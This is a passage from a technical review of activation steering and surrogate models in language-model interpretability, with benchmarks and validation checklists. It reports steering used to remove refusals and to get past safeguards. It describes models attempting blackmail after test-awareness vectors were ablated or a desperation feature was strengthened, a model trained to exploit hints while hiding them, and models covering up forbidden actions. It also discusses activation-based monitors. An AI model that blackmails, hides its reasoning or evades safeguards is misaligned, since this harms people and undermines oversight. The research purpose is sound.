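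This study comes close to measuring surrogate error and steering failure together. Applying the logit lens to a decoder vector amounts to predicting that later layers will pass the vector on unchanged, and the output score tests that prediction on the real network. Features that failed the test also steered worse. The evidence is incomplete because a low score could mean either that the later layers turned the edit into something else or that they passed it on as predicted but too weakly to matter. Arad and colleagues' separate measure of success is also partly circular because it counts the same 20 words in the generated text. The AxBench ratings don't have that problem, since the judge looks for the labelled concept.

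Their procedure has a second possible source of harm. By their formula, they replace the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction and don't add the reconstruction error back. This makes an unplanned change to the activation in every steered run, even at a strength of zero. That change could cause some loss of fluency, but their results don't separate its effect from the feature's.

### Better labels for the same features

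In *Steering LLMs?*, a later reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attribute the poor steering results to the feature labels. They instead labelled SAE features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum, then tuned the steering strength for each match.

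On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 random features with the usual Neuronpedia labels, their scores were about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported. Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only slightly. Accurate labels therefore seem to explain much of the improvement, and a feature with the right label often produces its concept as well as detecting it.

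The comparison favours SAEs in that Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the features matched best, while Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance. It also disadvantages SAEs, because the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that plainly contained the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also think prompting is a hard baseline to match, since developers train these models to follow prompts. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for deployed models.

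Accurate labels aren't enough to choose among several related features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several methods and tasks that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best. SAEs often split one concept into several features. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, so selecting only the top-ranked features can leave out others that would have helped.

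Some features hardly steer the model at any reasonable strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) started with the 300 features that best distinguished task prompts from neutral ones, then discarded those that barely changed the output at a reference strength. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 never reached the threshold for successful steering within the range tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that later layers contain more output features, but the two studies may scale their edits differently. Arad and colleagues set the strength of an edit as a multiple of the largest feature activation on the prompt, so their edits grow where activations are larger.

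These failures to reach the threshold appeared in trials on the network itself, which did not test a forecast. A surrogate with accurate gains could have predicted them and made the trials unnecessary.

### Strong steering from a detector

Recursive feature machines steer well without any model of later layers. Mikhail Belkin, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two coauthors published this use of them in *Science* in February 2026. At each layer, the method trains a nonlinear predictor f to tell from an activation x how strongly a concept is present. It then computes the predictor's gradient at each of n training activations and averages the products of each gradient with itself:

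M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction that M stretches most. Multiplying each gradient by itself prevents opposite gradients from cancelling. For gradients of (2, 0) and (−2, 0.2), the plain average is (0, 0.1), which has no component along the first axis, while the top eigenvector of M lies almost exactly along it. The method then gives more weight to the directions that mattered, retrains the predictor and repeats the calculation.

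These gradients describe the predictor, which only has to recognize the concept, so later layers may not respond to the same direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, gives the example of English and Chinese. A predictor could tell the two languages apart using almost any direction that separates them. Moving along one of these directions also makes a model translate, but the reason isn't obvious, and the paper treats it as an open question.

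According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept's vectors took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. The team applied the steering method to 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places, and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

The quality of the vector made a large difference. When the experimenters steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, vectors from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, never produced a valid translation. Recursive feature machines gave the best results. The experimenters ran 15 of the top-rated translations. Fourteen worked and passed at least five tests, and the other needed one curly brace removed.

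Poor vectors also introduced false statements. One test was meant to make Llama-3.1-8B read "Newton" as the American football player Cam Newton instead of the physicist. With the PCA vector, the model called Newton a three-time basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, and with a vector from linear regression, it said he invented baseball in 1876. With the vector from the recursive feature machine, it described the football player. But when the model was steered toward the physicist, even the best method made it describe a nonexistent English mathematician called Cam Newton who lived from 1646 to 1727. This answer counted as a success because the test measured only which Newton the model described.

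These runs used the same later layers and differed only in their vectors, so the difference in accuracy comes from how the experimenters obtained the vectors. The experimenters picked a few examples as illustrations, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

A larger test confirms that steering success depends heavily on the extraction. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that the earlier settings for recursive feature machines successfully steered only 49.3% of the 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. Those settings always took activations from the same token, one of four that introduce the model's reply. Using a different one of the four raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to 75%, but lowered it for moods from 99% to 73%.

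Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose a token separately at each layer. Half of the training prompts begin with a sentence that sets up the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Choosing the token that attends most to that sentence raised the success rate to 78.2%. The rate rose to about 95% when they also trained the predictor on the amount of attention instead of a yes-or-no label and steered only at layers where attention to the sentence was clearly above chance.

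Nearly half of the concepts had therefore seemed impossible to steer only because of how the experimenters extracted and applied the vectors. Surrogate error did not cause these failures, and fixing them didn't require predicting what later layers would do. The success rate measures whether the concept appeared, but doesn't show what else the edits changed.

### Linking features across layers

Steering at one layer may fail because later layers undo its effect or because other parts of the network supply the same information. Editing several layers can help if the edits don't work against one another. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) link each SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B to the feature in the previous layer whose decoder vector points in the most similar direction.

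To test these links, researchers removed a predecessor and checked whether the later feature switched off. It switched off more often when they removed the most similar feature than when they removed one at random from the five most similar. If a feature had several active predecessors, removing one weakened it less, so a single edit can fail because the others still activate the feature.

When Laptev and colleagues suppressed a scientific theme, editing linked features across many layers worked better than editing one layer. Strengthening a theme was harder to do cleanly, because spreading the edits over several layers usually brought out the topic more strongly but could make the text less coherent. The links can also help explain why strengthening a feature for religion and God could make the text sound biblical, since that feature was linked to biblical material in earlier layers.

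*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further. It links two features in neighbouring SAE layers if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps up to 30 links that are more common on prompts with the unwanted behaviour than on contrasting prompts. At each layer, it averages the decoder vectors of the linked features and adds a multiple of that average to the residual stream.

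A threshold of 0.10 is above chance, since random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. But two vectors at the threshold are 84 degrees apart. The links also don't estimate how much one feature would change another, and on Gemma they jump over six layers at a time. Saadatinia and colleagues describe them as approximations to causal influence. CircuitSteer's map therefore shows which features are related, but it can't be used to forecast an edit's effect as a transcoder or a Jacobian can.

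They compared it with eight other methods on two datasets of toxic text, one of angry text, and one of sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views). The scores below are reductions in the unwanted behaviour, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. A setting counted only if the reduction was at least 0.02 and the text's perplexity was between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value.

| Model and behaviour | CircuitSteer | Best other method |
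|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.113 | 0.119 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy | 0.057 | None qualified |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 |

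CircuitSteer was the only method with a usable setting in all eight tests, but it had the largest effect in only three. Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, had a larger effect than CircuitSteer in four tests and a smaller one in a fifth, but had no usable setting in the other three. CircuitSteer was therefore more reliable, but not consistently stronger. With Llama, CircuitSteer's effect on the Jigsaw prompts was too small to be statistically significant.

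The lower perplexity limit is lenient. Repetitive text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, and Saadatinia and colleagues set the limit to exclude only collapsed text. In one of their follow-up tests, CircuitSteer's output on Llama had a perplexity of 0.12 times the original and still counted as usable, though text with a perplexity that low may well be repetitive.

### What the links contribute

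Saadatinia and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The next table gives the reduction at one fixed strength for each model.

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| Links without the similarity test | Not usable | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Random projection in place of the SAE | Not usable | 0.062 | Not usable | Not usable |
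| One layer only | Not usable | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Only the full method reduced sycophancy on Gemma with acceptable fluency, which is the best evidence for the links. On Llama, however, steering one layer reduced sycophancy more than the full method did, and raised perplexity to only 1.04 times the original, compared with 1.49 times for the full method. On Gemma, the method reduced toxicity slightly more without the similarity test, and even random directions achieved most of the full method's reduction. A fall in toxicity by itself is therefore weak evidence that an edit reached the right mechanism.

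A different comparison suggests that the choice of features does limit damage. When Saadatinia and colleagues added difference-in-means vectors at the same layers that CircuitSteer uses, perplexity went out of range at most strengths, and using more layers didn't improve the behaviour. In another test, they steered Gemma on harmless prompts, where a method for reducing toxicity should change little. Median perplexity rose from 27.5 to 30.4 with CircuitSteer, and to 41.8 or 46.0 with difference-in-means vectors at a single layer.

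Choosing edits from a map of the network's features can therefore make steering less harmful. For example, edits chosen from *DifFRACT*'s graphs destroyed fewer objects in images than edits chosen by the best rule based on activations. But neither result shows that the benefit came from accurate forecasts. CircuitSteer makes no forecasts, and Saadatinia and colleagues measured only the resulting text, so a worse map might have done as well on some tasks.

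### Reversed effects

On Gemma, most of the methods that Saadatinia and colleagues tested left sycophancy nearly unchanged, and some increased it. These results are averages over many prompts, so even a method that reduces sycophancy on average can increase it on some prompts. For example, if an edit lowers the score by 0.2 on 64 of 100 prompts and raises it by 0.2 on the other 36, the average reduction is 0.056. CircuitSteer achieved about this reduction on Gemma, but the average doesn't show whether it also increased sycophancy on some prompts.

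There are at least two explanations for a reversal. The vector may be wrong for some prompts because the difference between wanted and unwanted behaviour points in another direction for those prompts. Or it may be right for small edits but wrong for large ones because the network's response is nonlinear. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues' results support the second explanation. They measured the curvature that a linear surrogate leaves out and found that steering along sharp directions, where linear forecasts are least reliable, often moved behaviour the wrong way. This is stronger evidence of surrogate error than a reversal alone, but they didn't plan the edits with a surrogate and compare its forecast with the outcome. Either explanation could account for the increases in sycophancy on Gemma.

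### Knowledge and reasoning

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. With strong CircuitSteer edits, accuracy on MMLU fell from 46% to 43% for Gemma-2-2B and from 67.2% to 64.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma fell from 23.6% to 22.0% and Llama from 82.4% to 80.0%. Saadatinia and colleagues regard these abilities as essentially preserved. That is fair for Llama, but guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25%, so Gemma lost 3 of its 21 points above chance, about a seventh.

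Skifstad and colleagues' controller, which plans with a surrogate, lowered the MMLU scores of two Qwen models by more than seven points. Surrogate error is a possible cause, since an inaccurate Jacobian could push part of the edit into directions that carry knowledge. The drop could also come from the cost function, which has no term for answering other questions correctly, so even a controller with perfect Jacobians could have caused it. Replacing the fixed Jacobians with exact ones for each prompt, while changing nothing else, would help distinguish these explanations.

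### Straight edits and curved concepts

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the activations for a concept lie on a curve, the line can pass through a region that activations from ordinary text don't reach. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* demonstrates this with the days of the week in Llama-3.1 8B. When the model answers questions such as "Which day comes five days after Sunday?", its activations form seven clusters roughly in a circle. Its output probabilities also form a circle, because when the model answers Monday, it also gives some probability to Sunday and Tuesday.

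Goodfire fitted a curve through the clusters and compared two ways of steering from Monday to Friday. Moving along the curve shifted the probability smoothly to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. Moving in a straight line produced noisy output in between, including words that weren't days.

If the days lie on a perfect circle, a straight line between two days passes closer to the centre the farther apart they are. The midpoint between neighbouring days is at 90% of the radius from the centre, close to normal activations. The midpoint is at 62% between Monday and Wednesday, and at 22% between Monday and Friday. An activation at this last midpoint is nearly in the middle of the circle, so it resembles all the days about equally but none of them closely. A weak edit that stops partway can therefore do more damage than one that goes all the way to Friday.

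Goodfire also searched for edits that would move the output smoothly from one day to the next, without using the curve in the activations. The resulting activations followed a similar curve, which is evidence that the network itself uses this shape. Goodfire found comparable structure for months, letters and ages, and in a model that predicts the position of a car rolling on a hill.

Here the evidence shows that a wrong simplified model causes the failure. The straight line and the curve both lead from one day to another in the same network, and replacing the line with the curve removes the stray words. But this simplified model describes where activations lie, not how later layers respond, so the experiment doesn't test the accuracy of a transcoder or a Jacobian. A surrogate of later layers might predict the stray words correctly if it remained accurate so far from ordinary activations.

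A related problem arises when the wanted behaviour takes two forms. *Kernelized Activation Steering* illustrates this with a diagram in which the unsteered activations lie between two target clusters. Suppose the unsteered activations centre on (0, 0) and the targets on (−2, 1) and (2, 1). The difference in means is (0, 1), which moves the centre of the activations to a point midway between the clusters, 2 units from each. Changing the steering strength can't bring it closer to either. If the clusters were at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the difference would be zero and there would be no steering vector. The paper's method instead moves each activation towards nearby target examples, so the direction depends on where the activation starts. The diagram explains how an edit could fail or have no effect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in language models.

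### Weakened safety behaviour

People can use steering to remove a model's refusals. CircuitSteer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 89% to zero, and UC San Diego reports that recursive feature machines could also get past a model's safeguards. Weaker refusal was the goal in both cases, so neither is evidence that steering for harmless purposes also weakens refusal.

The results suggest how a side effect could arise. If refusal depends on a direction r of length 1, adding αv to the activation moves it by α(v · r) along r, whatever the purpose of the vector v. With α = 10 and a dot product of −0.2, an edit meant to change the tone of a reply also moves the activation 2 units away from refusal. How much this changes the model's answers depends on the later layers and on how close the model already was to complying.

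In Gurnee and colleagues' email scenario, editing one thing measurably weakened safety behaviour elsewhere. The model attempted blackmail only after they ablated the vectors for words about tests and fiction. Surrogate error is a possible cause, because they chose the vectors with an averaged Jacobian. But the edit may also have worked as intended, and a model that no longer recognizes a test may behave as it would in a real situation. In that case, a more accurate surrogate would have made no difference.

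None of the general measures above would reliably detect such a change. AxBench uses ordinary instructions, MMLU and GSM8K test knowledge and mathematics, and a model can comply with a dangerous request in fluent text.

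## Checks to run before steering with a surrogate

Control engineers validate a model on fresh data before they use it. For a surrogate of a neural network, the fresh data must include edits as well as prompts. The table lists six checks, all run on the original network.

| Check | What to measure | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | Forecast error on prompts that played no part in finding the direction or fitting the surrogate | The forecast carries over to similar prompts | Accuracy on other kinds of text |
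| New edits | Predicted and measured changes for edits absent from the fitting | The surrogate predicts responses as well as outputs | Accuracy in untested directions |
| Size sweep | Forecast error as the edit grows | The range of sizes in which the forecast holds | That edits in this range are harmless |
| Several depths | Predicted and measured activations at layers after the edit | The edit travels roughly as forecast | Effects on text the model writes later |
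| Random directions | Effects of equally large random edits | The chosen direction matters | That it works through the expected mechanism |
| Side effects | Abilities and safety behaviour listed before tuning | Damage to the listed items is small | Damage to anything else |

### Fresh prompts and fresh edits

Nettasinghe and Joseph use different prompts to find the direction, fit the surrogate and test it. An experimenter who also tunes the layer or the strength needs a fourth set of prompts, because the best of several hundred settings will usually score better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones. The sets should also differ in content. If the test prompts are only rewordings of the fitting prompts, such as questions about the same capital cities, the test will overstate how well the surrogate generalizes.

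Overlap can also make a result look more precise than it is. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) had about four samples of written reasoning per question, so they repeated some of their error estimates by resampling whole questions instead of single samples.

If the experimenter used trial edits to fit the surrogate, they should test it on different ones. For example, training a transcoder with Olah's Jacobian penalty already involves tiny random edits, so the test should use larger edits in directions that a planner would choose. The experimenter should compare the sizes of the predicted and measured effects as well as checking their correlation. Comparing the surrogate with a simple forecast, such as assuming that later layers pass the edit on unchanged, also helps, because a surrogate that predicts no better than this isn't worth building.

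### A sweep of edit sizes

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested eight edit sizes, each time taking the difference between the effects of a positive and a negative edit. This measures slope well but cancels some of the curvature. In the earlier example, the loss changes by −0.1s + 0.5s². The difference gives a slope of −0.1 at every size, which matches a linear surrogate exactly. But an edit of 0.5 raises the loss, while the surrogate predicts a fall. A sweep meant to find a usable strength should therefore record positive and negative edits separately.

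In an example with invented numbers, a surrogate predicts that each unit of an edit will raise a concept score by 0.3. The experimenter tests this on 100 new prompts and also asks 100 unrelated questions. Before starting, the experimenter writes down a stopping rule. The edit doubles at each step, and the sweep stops at the first size where any of these things happens:

- the average change differs from the forecast by more than 20%
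- fewer than 90 prompts move in the predicted direction
- more than two unrelated answers change

| Edit size | Predicted change | Average measured change | Error | Prompts moving as predicted | Unrelated answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% | 99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% | 99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 5% | 98 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 10% | 95 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 2.16 | 10% | 81 | 4 |

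The sweep stops at 8 because 19 prompts failed to move as predicted, so the largest size that passed is 4. The average error is no worse at 8 than at 4, but only because larger changes on other prompts hid those failures. To raise the score by 2, the surrogate would recommend an edit of 6.7, which is more than 4. The experimenter could try sizes between 4 and 8, divide the edit among several layers, or compute a new Jacobian at an edited activation. Each of these changes the plan, so the final choice needs a test on prompts that the sweep didn't use.

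Stopping at the first failure also guards against coincidental matches. If the real response rises above the predicted line and later falls below it, the two must cross in between, and the forecast will look perfect at the size where they cross.

The pattern of errors can help to identify their cause. Suppose that the real response to an edit of size s is gs + cs² and the surrogate predicts hs. The error relative to the prediction is then

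(g − h)/h + cs/h

The first term comes from a wrong slope and is the same at every edit size. The second comes from curvature and doubles when the edit size doubles. A steady 30% error at all small sizes therefore requires a better surrogate or a simple rescaling, while an error that grows with size requires smaller edits.

### Depth, random directions and side effects

A surrogate can predict the final score correctly just because its errors cancel. Suppose it predicts that an edit will add 1 to the score directly and 1 through an attention head, but in the real network the edit adds 2 directly and nothing through the head. The totals agree, but a plan that relies on the head will fail. Comparing the surrogate's activations with the network's just after the edit, a few layers later and near the output would reveal the mistake.

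*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on unedited runs. They replaced only the first few layers of a network, only the last few, or a single layer with surrogates, and measured how far the output moved from the original. It moved less when they replaced fewer layers, which suggests that the later surrogate layers weren't compensating for errors in the earlier ones.

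Random edits should have the same length as the planned edit, act at the same layers and tokens, and get the same tuning. If an experimenter tries a useless direction at 36 layers, and each layer has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there is an 84% chance that at least one layer will seem to work. When Angdembay and colleagues look for information in a model's activations, they correct for this by shuffling the labels many times, taking the best layer for each shuffle, and comparing these results with the best layer for the real labels. For steering, the equivalent is to let every random direction use its own best layer. If 3 of 99 random directions then do at least as well as the planned one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04.

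Comparing the chosen feature with similar ones is a harder test than comparing it with random directions, which are often easy to beat because most of them do very little. Anthropic examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a blackmail scenario like the one described earlier. The downstream connections of one feature suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while those of the others suggested that they were involved only in discussing it. Strengthening the first feature made the model attempt blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. A comparison with random directions would have shown that the first feature mattered, but not that its connections helped distinguish it from similar features.

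The experimenter should choose the side-effect measures and their limits before tuning, because it's easy to find some benchmark that a finished edit leaves unharmed. The measures should include refusal of harmful requests, even when the edit has nothing to do with safety. If a steered model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Getting that upper end down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

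### Explicit pass criteria for tabular models

Few studies state in advance how good a surrogate has to be. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) does so for transformers that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones. Its surrogates are simple rules. For TabPFNv2, the rule uses the attention weights at layer 9 to take a weighted vote among the labels of the rows that receive attention. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the final activations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest.

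They call a rule faithful if it meets four conditions:

- its probabilities have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's
- its answers agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement)
- it survives an intervention that keeps only the components the rule names

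TabPFNv2's rule met the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets and TabICLv2's on 43. A voting rule for a third model, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but fell 4.5 points short in accuracy, so Biloš and colleagues didn't count it as faithful. They call the thresholds conventional and found that moving those for correlation and accuracy by 0.05 changed the result for only a few datasets.

The verdict on TabPFNv2 is less certain than it looks from the count alone. In another comparison on the same 49 datasets, its rule fell short by 5.0 points on average, more than Mitra's did. If both figures describe the same runs and 40 datasets were within 3 points, the other nine must have fallen short by an average of about 14 points or more. A surrogate can therefore pass on most datasets and still be badly wrong on the rest. The vote also matched the model less closely as the number of classes grew.

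The intervention condition provides information that matching outputs can't. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at layer 9 uniform, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what it would get by always choosing the most common class. This shows that the model depends on that attention pattern, though later MLPs may also contribute when there are many classes. Biloš and colleagues also used the rules to design attacks, such as changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention, and the models failed as predicted.

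Using these criteria for steering would require adding a limit on the error in predicted changes, because none of the four conditions checks whether the rule predicts how much the output changes when an edit gets slightly larger. Reconstruction error can't replace this limit. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, it was a poor guide even to predictions without edits.

### How large an edit an answer withstands

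A size sweep can also measure the network itself. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, October 2026) defines the causal robustness margin as the smallest internal edit that changes a model's answer. It calls a small margin "mechanistic uncertainty", meaning that the model's computation is fragile, not that a researcher is unsure of the mechanism behind it.

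Their edits use the Jacobian lens. For each question, they find the word that most often ranks first in the lens across the last ten layers, just before the model answers. They add or subtract that word's lens vector at all ten layers. The strength α is the ratio of the edit's length to the activation's length. They raise α from 0.01 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01, stopping at the first answer with a different meaning.

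Komanduri and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Correct answers had larger average margins than wrong ones in all 15 combinations. On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, Llama-3.1-8B had an average margin of 0.127 when it was right and 0.043 when it was wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen correct one ranged from 55.8% to 75.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

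The margin is therefore a modest detector of mistakes. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which requires only an ordinary run of the model, did better in 11 of the 15 combinations. Adding the margin to entropy raised the detection score for Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA from 0.783 to 0.808, but lowered the score for all three models on medical exam questions. Adding the margin to self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree, gave the most consistent gains. On TriviaQA, it raised Gemma's score from 0.653 to 0.752.

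A linear approximation helps explain the margin's overlap with entropy. If the current answer leads its rival by 2 points and each unit of α closes the gap by 20 (the gain), the margin is 2/20 = 0.1. Entropy reflects the lead but carries little information about the gain, so the margin can add some information. This also suggests testing a surrogate by having it predict each question's margin before the sweep measures it.

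In another experiment, Komanduri and colleagues trained the models on encyclopedia text about selected subjects and then measured the margins again. Llama's accuracy on those subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%. On questions it got right only after training, the average margin grew from 0.040 to 0.072, and on those it still got wrong, the margin shrank slightly. But Qwen2.5-7B's margin rose almost as much on subjects it hadn't studied (0.016) as on those it had (0.018), so training may have made its answers harder to change in general.

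These margins apply only to the vectors used in the sweep. To learn whether a steering edit will disturb unrelated answers, a planner has to repeat the sweep along that edit's direction.

### When the model changes

Developers keep training their models, and a surrogate that passed every check on one version may fail on the next. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separate the cost of an outdated SAE from a change that makes the activations harder to reconstruct. They define the staleness penalty as

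staleness = error of the old SAE on the new model − error of the best refitted SAE on the new model

They analyse this with a simplified linear autoencoder that keeps only a few directions. Suppose it keeps one direction out of two, and the old model's activations have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Keeping the first axis loses 1. In the new model, the variances are 2 and 3. The old autoencoder now loses 3, while a refitted one keeps the second axis and loses 2, so the staleness penalty is 1. Refitting can't remove the rest of the increase, from 1 in the old model to 2 in the new one.

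Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation. They compared each generation with a control trained for as long on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The original SAEs reconstructed Pythia's activations less and less accurately, while on Gemma the damage was mostly in the last of the three layers tested.

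Continued training of the SAEs largely restored reconstruction, but on Pythia it didn't restore the usefulness of individual features. Classifier performance recovered only when the classifiers could use all the features, not just the best few. The linear analysis shows how this can happen. If a concept lies along one feature, with coordinates (1, 0), and refitting rotates both features by 45 degrees, its coordinates become about (0.71, 0.71). The reconstruction is identical, but editing one feature now changes only part of the concept. An experimenter who refits a surrogate should therefore repeat the steering tests for each feature.

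More ordinary training often does less damage than five generations of training on a model's own output. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that SAEs trained on base models worked almost as well on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar transfer for a language model that writes by filling in masked words, except at the deepest layer tested. In *SAEPO* (2026), 94.3–97.1% of a model's 1,000 most frequently active features stayed in the top 1,000 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

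Average losses can hide drift in the direction a planner cares about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data. Their overall losses were similar, but the base SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat version. This means about 26% of the squared length of the base SAE's reconstruction is perpendicular to the true direction, versus about 4% for the chat version.

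Training a model to reason at length can change its MLPs much more. Hu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and replaced its MLPs with those of the base model it was trained from. The resulting model's most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Even transcoders that copied the base model's MLPs perfectly would do no better, so they would be inadequate for the reasoning model.

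Training a new surrogate from scratch isn't always necessary. Hu and colleagues kept the base MLPs and trained small transcoders, called adapters, to add only what reasoning training had changed. This cut the disagreement to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features were active, while fine-tuning the MLPs directly cut it to 8.5%. They also found that about 2.5% of the adapter features were responsible for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing those features from the adapter more than halved response length without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The result carried over to the original reasoning model, where suppressing the same features also shortened responses but slightly lowered accuracy.

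Another option is to use the model's own neurons, which always belong to its current version. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that vectors taken from individual neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Using neurons removes the need to retrain a dictionary, though a neuron's label or effect may still change with further training.

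### Using the mismatch as an alarm

A surrogate built before a model was further trained can show where that training changed the model. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. It answered correctly 98% of the time with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned a hint. They then applied cross-layer transcoders made for the original model to the trained one. The new reconstruction errors were concentrated in layers 20–23, and two features that were inactive in the original model were active on every tested prompt.

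The alarm couldn't identify what had changed. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change from training, which included harmless changes of format. Singhal and Kumar found that the errors with correct and incorrect hints had a correlation of 0.971, and took this as proof that the model hides hints in the same way whatever they contain. But if most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the correlation would be high anyway. A control like the one Gupte and colleagues use would help. One could train a second copy on the same format without hints and look for errors that appear only in the first copy.

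Monitoring of this kind has become a higher priority at Anthropic. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that the team has had to investigate real cases of misbehaviour, including models trying to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

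Translating activations into text is one of the approaches Anthropic has found more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so these tools need independent checks, just as transcoders do. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but according to Lindsey they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A steering experiment could use such a monitor as one measure of side effects. But the edit changes the activations that the monitor reads, so the experimenter would first have to check that the monitor still works on a steered model.
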